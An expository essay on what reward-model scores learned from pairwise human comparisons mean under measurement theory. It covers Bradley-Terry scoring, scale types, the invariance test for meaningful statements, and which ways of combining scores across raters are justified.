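# What reward-model scores learned from pairwise comparisons mean, and which combinations of them across raters are meaningful

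## Reward models, pairwise comparisons and types of scale

A reward model is a computer model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score, which should be higher the better people would judge the response to be. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, use reward models in place of human judges, who cannot read every response that a language model writes during its training. A reward model usually learns its scores only from choices in which a person, the rater, looks at two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. People readily treat these scores like any other measurement, saying that one response is twice as good as another or adding up the scores from two raters' models. Whether these claims and sums mean anything depends on how far the raters' choices determine the scores, which is a question for measurement theory,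 the study of what numbers can represent.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. They then gather people's preferences between responses and train a reward model on them. Finally, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. A reward model is also useful without reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses to one prompt, and the system returns the highest-scoring one.

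Raters often record how strongly they prefer a response as well as which one they prefer. A common form has five points, from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better". Some early projects used eight points, which rules out ties. Developers mostly discard these grades before training and keep only which response won. Meta's training formula for Llama 2, however, took the strength of the preference into account, but Lambert reports that the team dropped that term for Llama 3 after its benefit shrank with scale. Raters may also rank several responses at once. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, they ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and each ranking yields 6 to 36 pairs.

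### From choices to scores

The usual bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The model assumes that a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The log-odds of the preference equal the difference between the two scores. If the scores are 2.0 and 0.5, the difference is 1.5, so the rater prefers the higher-scoring response with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 82%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. The formula depends only on the difference, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would also give 82%.

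Training runs this formula backwards. The developers feed in many pairs together with the raters' choices and adjust the reward model until the recorded choices are as probable as they can make them. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)).

If the first response scores 2.0 and the second scores 0.5, the loss is 0.20 when the rater chooses the first and 1.70 when the rater chooses the second, so a surprising choice changes the scores much more than an expected one. Over many repetitions, the average loss is lowest when the predicted probability matches the observed frequency. If a rater picked the first response in 82 comparisons out of 100, the gap with the lowest average loss is log(82/18), or about 1.5, so the score gap expresses how often one response beats the other.

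In practice, no rater answers the same question a hundred times. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, compare reward modelling with a public arena in which chatbots compete. The arena ranked 130 chatbots on more than 1.7 million comparisons, whereas a dataset for reward modelling often has only N/2 comparisons for N responses, so each response is compared with one other, once. That is too little data to estimate a separate score for every response. The reward model instead computes the score from a numerical representation of the text, so what it learns from some responses carries over to similar ones, including those no rater has read.

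The formula also needs a source of inconsistency, since a rater who followed fixed scores would always pick the higher-scoring response. Sun and colleagues describe one possible source, in which each annotator is drawn at random from a population and adds a personal bias to the value of each response. The difference between two such biases follows a logistic distribution. If it followed a normal distribution instead, the model would be the one the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed in 1927, and the same gap of 1.5 would mean a preference of 93% rather than 82%. The randomness can also come from within one person. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, interprets the formula as describing people who make mistakes, and make more of them when the two responses are close in value. A reward model for a single rater needs this second interpretation, because there is no population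 of annotators to produce the randomness.

### Several scores for one response

Most reward models pool the choices of all raters and learn one score per response. This works badly when raters persistently disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) gives the example of one user who prefers a formal response and another who prefers a casual one. A shared reward model averages their preferences, gives the two responses nearly equal scores, and satisfies neither user. *PEBS* (2026) describes the same problem statistically, as fitting an average rater who matches no actual rater, and corrects the scores with a separate slope and intercept for each rater.

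Other researchers go further and give each rater or group its own reward model. As *PerSPL* (2026) notes, a personal model has little data to learn from, because it has only the few judgements its user has supplied rather than everybody's. Freedman addresses this by learning a small set of shared reward functions from all raters together and describing each rater by a few weights on them. She cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough to find a new user's weights. In her proof of concept, which uses simulated annotators, several of these personal reward models form a jury. Each model ranks the candidate responses, and a voting rule picks the winner. Splitting the raters does not always improve predictions much. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) sorted 21 workers into two groups with a reward model each. The pooled model predicted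 52.1% of held-out choices correctly and the two group models predicted 53.2% and 52.7%, where random guessing would get 50%.

One set of choices can also produce several scores. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each task and model size, differing only in their random seeds. The 25 were about equally accurate on held-out data; for the smallest size on one summarisation task, their accuracy averaged 65.8% with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. Yet on that task and on a dialogue task, two reward models with different seeds in pretraining (the first, general stage of training) chose different responses as the best of 16 candidates more than half the time. The team therefore combined the models in ensembles of five, hoping their errors would differ, and tried four ways of turning five scores into one: the mean, the median, the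 minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation.

Scores may also need to be combined across criteria. Lambert names helpfulness and harmlessness as two aims that developers pursued together early on, and a developer who trains one reward model for each has two scores to reconcile for every response. Relying on one criterion causes visible problems. Eisenstein and colleagues found that language models tuned for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, while those tuned for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long. Combining the scores for these two criteria raises a further complication, because the accuracy model learned from labels on individual texts and the quality model learned from comparisons.

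### Two raters, four responses

Take one prompt, four responses and two raters, each with a reward model of their own.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Rater 2 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sum | 3.2 | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Geometric mean | 1.16 | 1.41 | 0 | 0 |

Rater 1 scores B above A by 1.5, which gives an 82% probability of preferring B under the Bradley-Terry formula. Rater 2 scores A above B by 1.7, which gives an 85% probability of preferring A. Both raters score C and D below A and B. For either rater alone, best-of-n sampling returns the response with the highest score, which is B for Rater 1 and A for Rater 2. If the system must return one response to both raters, which of A and B is better for the two together?

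Pooling the two raters' choices hardly helps. If each rater contributed equally many choices between A and B, A would win about 51% of the time, and a single reward model fitted to those choices would score A less than 0.06 above B. The scores would be nearly tied because the raters have firm and opposite preferences, not because they are indifferent.

Suppose two raters' scores are 0.5 and 2.7 for A, and 2.0 and 1.0 for B. A has the higher sum, 3.2 to 3.0, but B has the higher geometric mean, 1.41 to 1.16. For two raters, the geometric mean is the square root of the product of their scores. Both rules are reasonable. A sum lets a larger gain for one rater outweigh a smaller loss for the other, while a product favors balanced scores like B's.

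The sum and the geometric mean rank A and B differently because the sum depends on differences between scores and the geometric mean depends on ratios. Rater 2's difference of 1.7 in favour of A is larger than rater 1's difference of 1.5 in favour of B, so A has the higher sum. Rater 1 scores B four times as high as A, while rater 2 scores A only 2.7 times as high as B, so B has the higher geometric mean. Before asking which rule is fairer, we should ask whether the raters' choices determine these differences and ratios at all.

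### Types of scale

The vocabulary for that question comes from a dispute about loudness. A 19-member committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years considering whether human sensation can be measured, but did not reach agreement. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, answered that there are several kinds of measurement, distinguished by which changes to the numbers leave a scale able to do everything it did before. Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, made this idea exact by defining measurement as assigning numbers to objects so that relations among the numbers mirror observed relations among the objects. Usually more than one assignment does this equally well. An admissible transformation turns one such assignment into another, and the scale type is the class of all admissible transformations. Four scale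 types matter for scores. In their definitions, s is the old number, and a and b are constants.

| Scale type | Admissible transformations | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing function of s | Places in a contest: 1, 2, 3 could become 10, 20, 700 |
| Interval | a·s + b, with a > 0 | Temperature: 20 °C becomes 68 °F (a = 1.8, b = 32) |
| Difference | s + b | Calendar years: 2026 becomes 2569 in the Thai solar calendar (b = 543) |
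| Ratio | a·s, with a > 0 | Mass: 10 kilograms becomes about 22 pounds (a ≈ 2.2) |

An ordinal scale leaves the most freedom, since any numbers that keep the order will do. An interval scale leaves both the unit and the zero point open to choice. Celsius and Fahrenheit, for example, differ in the size of a degree and in where zero falls. A difference scale fixes the unit but leaves the zero point free, and a ratio scale does the reverse.

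The difference scale is the least familiar of the four. Stevens's table does not include it, but Suppes and Zinnes do, and they credit the name to the philosopher Donald Davidson. Both works classify calendar dates as an interval scale, because time can be counted in days or months as well as in years. Calendar years form a difference scale only if everyone agrees to count in years.

Suppes and Zinnes insist that the scale type cannot be identified from the numbers alone, because it depends on what the evidence was and how the numbers represent it. If rater 1's scores of 0.5, 2.0, 0 and 0.3 recorded only a ranking, the numbers would look the same but would form an ordinal scale. Even for the same evidence, the scale type can depend on how the scores are written. Bradley-Terry scores have an older form as positive "strengths", u = e^r, with the probability of preferring the first item equal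 to u₁/(u₁ + u₂). In this form rater 1's strengths for B and A are 7.39 and 1.65, and 7.39/(7.39 + 1.65) is again 0.82. Doubling both strengths leaves that fraction unchanged. Suppes and Zinnes note that the comparisons determine strengths only up to multiplication by a positive constant, so the strengths form a ratio scale. Taking logarithms turns that multiplication into addition, so the same choices written as the usual scores give a difference scale.

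## When a statement about numbers is meaningful, and who disputes the test

When the same evidence supports many different sets of scores, we should rely only on statements that hold for all of them. Measurement theorists such as Suppes and Zinnes (1963) therefore define a statement about measurements as meaningful if its truth value stays the same under every admissible transformation of the scales involved.

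A statement about numbers is meaningful in this sense if changing the unit of measurement cannot change whether it is true, so a meaningful statement can be false or even absurd. Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2021) point out in *Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation* that it is meaningful to claim that a mouse weighs more than an elephant, because the claim is false in every unit. Suppes (1959) uses the sun as his example in *Measurement, Empirical Meaningfulness, and Three-Valued Logic*. The claim that the sun's mass is at least ten times the earth's is meaningful, but the claim that its mass exceeds 10⁶ is meaningless because its truth depends on a unit that the claim leaves out.

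Suppes and Zinnes consider the claim that today's maximum temperature is 1.10 times yesterday's. If the readings are 110 and 100 degrees Fahrenheit, the ratio is 1.10. In Celsius, the same readings are 43.3 and 37.8, a ratio of 1.15. Adding "in Fahrenheit" makes the claim true, but it then describes the weather relative to an arbitrary scale, which is not what someone asking about the weather wants to know.

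### From permitted statistics to meaningful statements

The definition grew out of a cruder rule. According to *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996), Stevens argued that researchers should use only statistics that stay the same whichever legitimate representation they choose. He held that medians need at least an ordinal scale, means an interval scale and geometric means a ratio scale. Robinson (1965) attributed much of the criticism of this rule to a lack of clarity in Stevens's position.

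Suppes and Zinnes made the test clearer by applying it to whole statements instead of operations. On an interval scale, it is meaningless to claim that the maximum temperatures of two days add up to more than the maximum of a third. With readings of 1, 2 and 2, the claim is true because 1 + 2 > 2. But if we move the zero point up by one degree, the readings become 0, 1 and 1, and the claim is false because 0 + 1 is not greater than 1. Yet it is meaningful to claim that January's mean temperature exceeds February's, although computing a mean also requires adding temperatures. So whether we may add numbers on an interval scale depends on what we use the result to claim.

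The mathematician Fred Roberts did much to spread the definition, and *Aggregation functions for decision making* (Marichal, 2009) takes it from Roberts's textbook. In a 1994 survey, quoted at length in *Ordinal vs. Ratio Revisited Again* (Fisher, 2004), Roberts traces the definition to Suppes and to Suppes and Zinnes, and finds it implicit in Stevens. He also reports that people in the field agree that invariance is desirable and that a meaningful statement must have it, which is slightly weaker than the definition. Suppes and Zinnes concede in a footnote that invariance may be necessary for meaningfulness without being sufficient.

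The test also has logical problems. If no unit is set, "this object has a mass of 4" is meaningless and so is its negation, but "it has a mass of 4 or it does not" passes because it is true in every unit. If we also require every part of a statement to pass, Suppes shows that ordinary logic leads from premises that pass to conclusions that fail. For example, "any number above 2 is above 1" passes, but it entails "if this object's mass is above 2, it is above 1", and both halves of that conclusion depend on the unit. Suppes explored a logic with a third value, meaningless, beside true and false. According to *All You Ever Wanted to Know About Meaningfulness*, Louis Narens later added meaningfulness to set theory as a basic concept alongside membership. These problems don't affect simple comparisons, such as which of two averages is larger, and those are the statements that matter most for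 scores.

### Paris and Rome

Ferrante and colleagues illustrate the test with five temperatures from each of two cities.

| | Temperatures | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris, °C | 2, 2, 4, 8, 36 | 10.4 | 5.40 |
| Rome, °C | 1, 2, 4, 15, 34 | 11.2 | 5.27 |
| Paris, °F | 35.6, 35.6, 39.2, 46.4, 96.8 | 50.72 | 46.74 |
| Rome, °F | 33.8, 35.6, 39.2, 59.0, 93.2 | 52.16 | 48.17 |

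Rome has a higher arithmetic mean temperature than Paris in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. Paris has the higher geometric mean in Celsius, but Rome has the higher geometric mean when the same temperatures are converted to Fahrenheit.

If we replace every reading s with a·s + b, where a > 0, each city's arithmetic mean m becomes a·m + b, so the larger mean stays larger. Comparing means is therefore meaningful for any data on an interval scale, as long as both sets of readings use the same scale.

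The geometric mean depends on ratios, which change when the zero point moves. The two cities can be compared by dividing each Paris reading by the Rome reading in the same position and multiplying the results. In Celsius the five ratios are 2, 1, 1, 0.53 and 1.06, and their product is about 1.13, so Paris has the higher geometric mean. Most of its advantage comes from a single pair, 2 degrees against 1. In Fahrenheit that pair becomes 35.6 against 33.8, a ratio of 1.05, and the product of all five falls to 0.86, so Rome has the higher geometric mean.

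The two kinds of mean disagree when the temperatures are in Celsius but not when the same temperatures are in Fahrenheit. Ferrante and colleagues grant that one can correctly explain why the means can disagree by pointing out that the geometric mean rewards gains at the low end, where Paris does better. But the disagreement arises only with the Celsius readings. The sum and the geometric mean likewise disagree over responses A and B, and we can't explain that by saying that one response has more balanced scores until we know which scales the raters' scores are on.

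### Are all the rescalings equally good?

The argument for the test has three steps:

1. Every admissible transformation produces numbers that represent the evidence equally well.
2. If a statement is true of some of these numbers and false of others, its truth depends on which numbers somebody chose.
3. Such a statement therefore gives no information about the thing measured.

Larroulet Philippi (2021), in *On Measurement Scales*, doubts that researchers often know little enough for step 1 to hold. Treating a scale as ordinal means treating every order-preserving change to its numbers as equally good, which makes sense only if we know nothing about the sizes of the gaps. His example is Mohs's scale of mineral hardness, the standard example of an ordinal scale, which ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by which can scratch which. Mohs himself thought that the gaps, apart from the one between 9 and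 10, did not differ much in size, and later work largely supported him.

Knowing that a scale is ordinal can be enough to show that a comparison is meaningless. Roberts describes two groups of three people, each rated on a five-point scale. The first group is rated 4, 4 and 4, and the second 5, 4 and 1, so the first has the higher mean, 4 to 3.33. Roberts then rescores the five points as 3, 20, 50, 100 and 200. This preserves their order, but now the second group has the higher mean, 101 to 100. If the scale is ordinal, both scorings are equally valid, so comparing the means is meaningless.

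However, Roberts's rescoring depends on very uneven gaps, with 100 at the top and 17 at the bottom. Suppose we know that no gap is three or more times as large as any other, a bound that Larroulet Philippi uses as an illustration. For the second group to have the higher mean, the gap between 4 and 5 must exceed the three gaps between 1 and 4 combined. The bound rules this out, so the first group has the higher mean on every scale the bound allows, even though we still do not know the size of any gap.

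Larroulet Philippi also argues from probability. If a researcher is unsure how uneven the gaps are and spreads her belief evenly over the possibilities, a higher computed average should make her somewhat more confident that the group really is higher. She would be justified in ignoring averages altogether only if she were certain that the gaps are extremely uneven, and it is hard to see what could make her certain.

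I think this objection is right about ordinal scales, but it doesn't refute the test. If we know something about the gaps, fewer transformations are admissible, and we can check which statements are invariant under those that remain. Suppes and Zinnes already allowed for this.

They remark that if the choice between Fahrenheit and Celsius were not arbitrary, some meteorological experiment would favour one of them and so narrow the class.

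Evidence can narrow the range of possible scores gradually. Suppose we know only which gaps between objects are larger than which. If three objects are scored 1, 1.5 and 3 and we keep the first two scores, any third score above 2 fits the evidence equally well. With twenty or more objects, and no gap very different in size from the rest, the same kind of evidence comes close to fixing an interval scale. A scale can therefore lie between the standard types, so it is useful to ask how much the scores could change and still fit the evidence.

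### Football numbers

The most famous objection is a story that Frederic Lord published in 1953. A statistician averages the numbers on football players' shirts, which serve only to tell the players apart, and defends this by pointing out that arithmetic works the same way wherever the numbers came from. On Lord's view, the scale type is therefore no reason to forbid taking a mean.

The story is less damaging than it looks. The statistician wants to know whether somebody has tampered with the machine that hands out the numbers. As Ferrante and colleagues report, Scholten and Borsboom showed that his averages are evidence about the machine and do not describe the players. Renumbering the players is therefore admissible if we only want to tell them apart, since the new numbers would work just as well, but it is inadmissible if we want to detect tampering, because it would destroy the evidence.

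Velleman and Wilkinson argued in 1993 that scale type depends on the question asked, not just on the data. The football numbers support this. Their argument rules out any fixed list of statistics that researchers may apply to a given column of numbers, but it doesn't refute step 2, because once we have settled on a question, only some renumberings preserve the evidence relevant to it.

Another defence separates statistics from measurement. John Gaito argued that a statistical test depends on assumptions such as normally distributed data, but not on scale type. Marcus-Roberts and Roberts accept this about the statistical test itself. They add that a researcher who wants to learn about a population, rather than about an arbitrary feature of the scale, should test only meaningful hypotheses. This seems the best way to separate the two questions. It would be a mistake to conclude that Paris was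 warmer than Rome from their geometric means of 5.40 and 5.27, even though those means were calculated correctly.

### Averaging search results

Researchers who evaluate search engines have argued over the same question. One common metric, reciprocal rank, scores a page of results as 1/k if the first relevant result is in position k. Suppose that on two queries, engine X puts the first relevant result in positions 1 and 4, while engine Y puts it in position 2 both times. X has the higher mean reciprocal rank (0.625 to 0.5), but Y has the better average position (2 to 2.5). The two measures always agree on which page is better for a single query, and can disagree only when we average over queries.

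Ferrante and colleagues conclude that most popular search metrics are not interval scales and that comparing their means is unsafe. They propose sorting all possible pages of results by the metric and using each page's place in that order as its score, which makes the steps between scores equal. Re-analysing standard test collections with these scores changed, on average, about 25% of the decisions about which systems differed significantly.

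Moffat (2022), in *Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval*, rejects both the criticism and the proposed fix. He argues that a metric represents how useful a page is to its users, and that usefulness can lie on a ratio scale. If 1/k matches the users' experience, other scores that only keep the order do not represent that experience equally well, and making the steps equal distorts the measurement. This amounts to denying step 1 for any well-chosen metric.

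Ferrante, Ferro and Fuhr (2022) object in *Response to Moffat's Comment on "Towards Meaningful Statements in IR Evaluation"* that Moffat uses "meaningful" in its everyday sense. They argue that having good reasons for a set of numbers does not make them an interval scale, which needs equally spaced steps.

Each side is partly right. The values that occur on an interval scale need not be evenly spaced, as the Paris temperatures of 2, 2, 4, 8 and 36 illustrate. Equal steps matter when comparisons of gaps are the only evidence, because objects in between are then needed to fix the scores, as in the example with three objects. Moffat's position depends on another kind of evidence, which a study of users could supply. Reciprocal rank falls by 0.5 between positions 1 and 2, and by another 0.5 between position 2 and no relevant result, so someone has to show that users find these two losses equally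 bad. Equal steps need the same support, since they imply that a user loses as much between positions 9 and 10 as between positions 1 and 2. The 25% figure measures only how often the choice of scores matters and can't be used to decide which scores are right.

*Categorical, Ratio, and Professorial Data* (2023) makes a further case for reciprocal rank. Stephen Robertson had earlier taken a neutral position, which Ferrante and colleagues quote. His example was blind feedback, a technique that expands a query with words from the top results. It raised the arithmetic mean of a metric called average precision but lowered the geometric mean. Robertson argued that if there is no reason to think any version of a metric has equal intervals, all versions are equally valid, and a conclusion is robust if it holds for all of them. He left open whether researchers should avoid conclusions that are not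 robust, but his check is very close to the invariance test.

### No fact, or a fact the data do not reach

Step 3 conflates two failures. A statement's truth value may change because there is no fact for the statement to describe, or because there is a fact but the data do not determine it.

Temperature provides an example of each. There is no fact about whether Celsius or Fahrenheit has the correct zero. The claim that 20 °C is twice as hot as 10 °C also fails the test, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, a ratio of 1.36. Yet temperatures do have ratios. The Kelvin scale starts at absolute zero, where there is no thermal motion, and on it the two temperatures are about 293 and 283, a ratio of 1.04. Calculating that ratio from Celsius or Fahrenheit readings requires knowing where absolute zero lies on those scales.

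The psychologist Joel Michell defends a view of measurement that allows for this second failure. According to Michell (2004), in *History and Philosophy of Measurement*, to measure is to estimate the ratio between a magnitude and a unit, and that ratio exists whether or not we have estimated it. Larroulet Philippi credits him with arguing persuasively that the whole issue is about valid inference, not meaningfulness. On this view, a non-invariant claim is faulty because the measurements do not justify it.

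The claim that rater 1 prefers B more strongly than rater 2 prefers A can be read in two ways. Their score gaps are 1.5 and 1.7, which correspond to rater 1 choosing B 82% of the time and rater 2 choosing A 85% of the time. If "more strongly" means "more consistently", these rates make the claim meaningful but false. Usually, people mean that the difference between the responses matters more to one rater than to the other. Choice rates can't show this, because a rater who cares a great deal but judges carelessly can produce the same 82% as one who cares little and judges carefully.

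Suppose strength of preference has a common scale, and let n₁ and n₂ be the two raters' levels of inconsistency on it. The strengths are then 1.5·n₁ and 1.7·n₂, and the claim is true if n₁ is more than about 1.13 times n₂. We can't estimate the ratio of n₁ to n₂ from the raters' choices, and collecting ten thousand more choices would only improve the estimates of the 82% and the 85%.

If there is no common scale, the claim is meaningless, because a preference is then just a pattern of choices, with no further strength to compare. Anyone who puts the two raters' scores in the same unit is deciding how much influence each rater should have, and that decision may be unfair but can't be inaccurate.

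If there is a common scale, the claim is true or false, but we do not know which. Treating the two units as equal is then a factual assumption that may be wrong, so it makes sense to look for other evidence, such as how much time each rater would give up to get the preferred response. That evidence is also imperfect, because an hour may matter more to one rater than to the other. An experiment to compare the raters would make sense, unlike one to find the correct zero for Celsius, but it is unclear whether it could succeed.

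We cannot use the invariance test to determine which of these situations we are in, and on either view the choices alone do not justify the claim. But if the strengths are real, even rough knowledge of the raters' relative inconsistency may help. Suppose we learned that neither rater was more than twice as inconsistent as the other, so that n₁/n₂ lay between 0.5 and 2. The claim would remain undecided, because the threshold of 1.13 falls inside that range. If rater 1's gap had been 4.0 instead of 1.5, the threshold would have been about 0.43, and the claim would have been true throughout the range.

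## What pairwise comparisons reveal about a rater's scores

How much a rater's choices reveal about her scores depends on what we can assume about her mistakes. Rater 1's scores for responses A, B, C and D were 0.5, 2.0, 0 and 0.3. For each of four cases, ordered from least to most information, the table gives another set of scores that would fit her choices equally well. The noise law is the rule that converts the gap between two scores into the probability that the rater chooses the better response.

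| What we know | A | B | C | D | Scale type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which response wins each pair | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 | Ordinal |
| How often it wins, under an unknown noise law | 0.5 | 100 | 0 | 0.3 | Between ordinal and interval |
| How often it wins, under logistic noise of unknown size | 15 | 30 | 10 | 13 | Interval |
| How often it wins, with the noise as the unit | 10.5 | 12 | 10 | 10.3 | Difference |

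### Choices without errors

A rater who never makes mistakes always picks the higher-scoring response. If rater 1 were like this, her answers on the six pairs formed by four responses would give the ranking B, A, D, C, and any scores in that order would fit. Asking her again would tell us nothing new, because she would repeat her answers. Adding more responses would hardly help either. If a new response ranked between B and A, its score would have to lie between theirs, but her choices wouldn't show which of the two it was closer to.

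### Choice rates under an unknown noise law

Mistakes are informative if they become more frequent as two responses get closer in value. Rater 1 chooses B over A 82% of the time and A over D only 55% of the time, which suggests that the first gap is larger. This inference needs one assumption, that the same noise law applies to every pair:

P(y₁ over y₂) = F(v(y₁) − v(y₂)).

Here v is the value the rater attaches to a response, and F is a strictly increasing function. So a higher choice rate means a larger gap in value, even if we do not know F.

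For rater 1, the gaps from smallest to largest are A–D, D–C, A–C, B–A, B–D and B–C. If C, D and A keep their scores of 0, 0.3 and 0.5, any score above 1.0 for B preserves this order. A score of 1.1 requires a steep noise law, under which the choice rate climbs from 62% at a gap of 0.5 to 82% at a gap of 0.6, while a score of 100 requires a very flat law. The assumption allows both laws, though they look odd.

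A larger set of responses narrows the possible values. If a response M beats A as often as B beats M, its value must lie halfway between those of A and B, whatever F is. If other responses lie halfway between M and A, halfway between M and B, and so on, the choice rates fix every response's position between A and B. Only the unit and the zero point remain free, so the values form an interval scale.

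Economists call a utility cardinal when the sizes of the differences between its values matter as well as their order. Gerard Debreu's *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility* (1958) examines how to derive such a utility from choice rates. Baccelli and Mongin (2016) find the same approach in Suppes's work, along with one based on choice under uncertainty, and present him as opposing the view in economics that only the order of utilities was acceptable.

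The usual argument for the logistic law comes from R. Duncan Luce, who proposed in 1959 that the probability of choosing an option from a set is proportional to the option's strength. Sun and colleagues trace the use of the Bradley-Terry model in reinforcement learning from human feedback to this rule. Luce's rule implies that odds multiply along a chain, which we can test. Rater 1's odds are 4.48 to 1 for B over A and 1.22 to 1 for A over D, so her odds for B over D should be 5.47 to 1, or 84.6%. Thurstone's normal law, fitted to the first two rates, predicts 84.9% for the third. Telling the two laws apart from that comparison alone would take about fifty thousand repetitions.

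Telling the logistic law from the normal law takes fewer comparisons when the gaps between scores are larger. Suppose one response beats a second 95.3% of the time, and the second beats a third equally often. The third should then beat the first about once in 400 comparisons under the logistic law, but only about once in 2,400 under the normal law. Even with large gaps, the test requires repeating the same comparison many times, and reward-modelling datasets rarely repeat a comparison at all.

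### The noise unit

Even if we know that the noise is logistic, we may not know how much of it there is. A fuller version of the model includes the rater's sensitivity, β, which is higher for raters who make fewer mistakes:

P(y₁ over y₂) = σ(β·(v(y₁) − v(y₂))).

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) gives a short proof that choices cannot determine both β and the unit of v. If we replace every value v with a·v + b, where a > 0, and replace β with β/a, every choice probability stays the same, because b disappears when we subtract one value from the other and a cancels against 1/a. Rater 1's 82% fits a value gap of 1.5 with a sensitivity of 1 and a gap of 15 with a sensitivity of 0.1 equally well. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) points out that the same cancellation occurs under normal noise.

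The Bradley-Terry model avoids the problem by setting β to 1, which makes the noise the unit. This is legitimate, but the scores then reflect a rater's sensitivity as well as how much she values the responses. If rater 1 became tired and her sensitivity fell by half, her score gap between B and A would shrink from 1.5 to 0.75 and her choice rate from 82% to 68%, even if her opinion of both responses stayed the same. Her scores therefore form a difference scale when used to describe how she chooses, but only an interval scale when used to measure the value behind her choices.

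Comparisons leave the zero point and a common scale factor undetermined even when each response has its own noise level, as in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026). Other kinds of labels can fix the scale, such as the two absolute thresholds per response in that paper or the fixed margins in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026).

### The constant for each prompt

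With the noise as the unit, what remains free follows from the training loss. Take a reward model r and add to each of its scores a number C(x) that depends on the prompt x but not on the response. The loss for one comparison becomes

−log σ([r(x, chosen) + C(x)] − [r(x, rejected) + C(x)]) = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)),

which is the loss we started with. Both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt, so C(x) always cancels, and we can choose it separately for each prompt. Adding 10 to every score on a cooking question and subtracting 3 from every score on a tax question changes no prediction. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, states this as a proposition and warns against reading a raw score as an absolute utility.

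No other change is possible. Suppose that two reward models, r and r′, predict the same probability for every pair of responses to prompt x. Because σ is strictly increasing, equal probabilities imply equal gaps. So if we pick any response y₀, then for every other response y,

r′(x, y) − r′(x, y₀) = r(x, y) − r(x, y₀).

Rearranging gives r′(x, y) − r(x, y) = r′(x, y₀) − r(x, y₀). The right-hand side does not depend on y, so the two models differ by the same amount on every response to the prompt.

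This argument assumes that comparisons connect all the responses, directly or through a chain. If raters compared only A with B and C with D, we could add 5 to the scores of both C and D without changing the prediction for either comparison, even if this moved them above B. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a dataset in which poems are compared only with poems and code only with code, which provides no basis for comparing a poem with code.

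A reward model still has to output a number for each response, so training settles on a constant for every prompt. This constant depends on the network's design, its starting weights and how it generalises from one text to another, not on the raters' choices. Developers can instead add a rule to set it, such as the small penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues use before combining reward models.

### Perfectly ordered data have no best fit

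So far the choice rates have been strictly between 0 and 100%. Suppose instead that rater 1 judges each of the six pairs once and picks the higher-scoring response every time. With her original scores, the six losses add up to 2.12. Doubling all the original scores reduces the total to 1.36, multiplying them by 10 reduces it to 0.18, and multiplying them by 100 reduces it to about two billionths.

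When the chosen response scores z higher than the rejected one, the loss on that comparison is log(1 + e^(−z)), which always falls as z grows. If every recorded winner has the higher score, multiplying all scores by a number above 1 widens every gap and lowers the loss on every comparison. The total loss approaches zero as the multiplier grows but never reaches it, so no finite set of scores fits best.

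If the responses split into two groups and one group won every comparison between them, the best fit pushes the groups' scores apart without limit, even if the results within each group are mixed. If B won all of its thirty comparisons while A, C and D each won some against one another, the best fit would push B's score up without limit and leave the gaps among the others finite.

Reward-modelling data tend to leave the size of score differences poorly determined. When raters judge each pair of texts only once, no pair has conflicting judgements, so a sufficiently flexible reward model could drive the loss towards zero by making the differences ever larger. Conflicting choices about similar texts limit this growth to some extent. Otherwise, the size of the scores depends on when the developers stop training and how heavily they penalise large scores.

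Suppose a rater chooses B over A once, and the developers add a penalty of 0.01 times the squared gap between the two scores. The best-fitting gap is 2.8, which predicts that B would win 94% of the time. With a penalty of 0.001 times the squared gap, the same single choice gives a gap of 4.7 and a prediction of 99%. The penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues use would not limit the gap, because it pulls the sum of the two scores towards zero, and the sum can be zero whatever the gap is.

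Choice rates close to 100% cause a milder form of the same problem. Moving from 50% to 51% changes the score gap by 0.04, but moving from 98% to 99% changes it by 0.70, so a small error in a rate near 100% produces a large error in the score. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural reward model trained on enough comparisons recovers the true scores up to an added constant, but the proof assumes that comparisons with nearly certain outcomes are rare. They conclude that raters should compare responses that are fairly close in value.

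### Which reward functions produce the same choices

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a general account of how much different kinds of data reveal about a reward function. It describes a data source as a function f that takes a reward function and returns the data it would generate with unlimited sampling. The invariance partition of f groups together the reward functions for which f returns the same data. Even with unlimited data, learning can only narrow the true reward function down to its group.

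Anything we compute from a learned reward function is a function, g, of that reward function. The comparison data are sufficient to determine the result if g gives the same output for all reward functions that the data cannot distinguish. The invariance test for meaningful statements is the special case in which g returns only "true" or "false".

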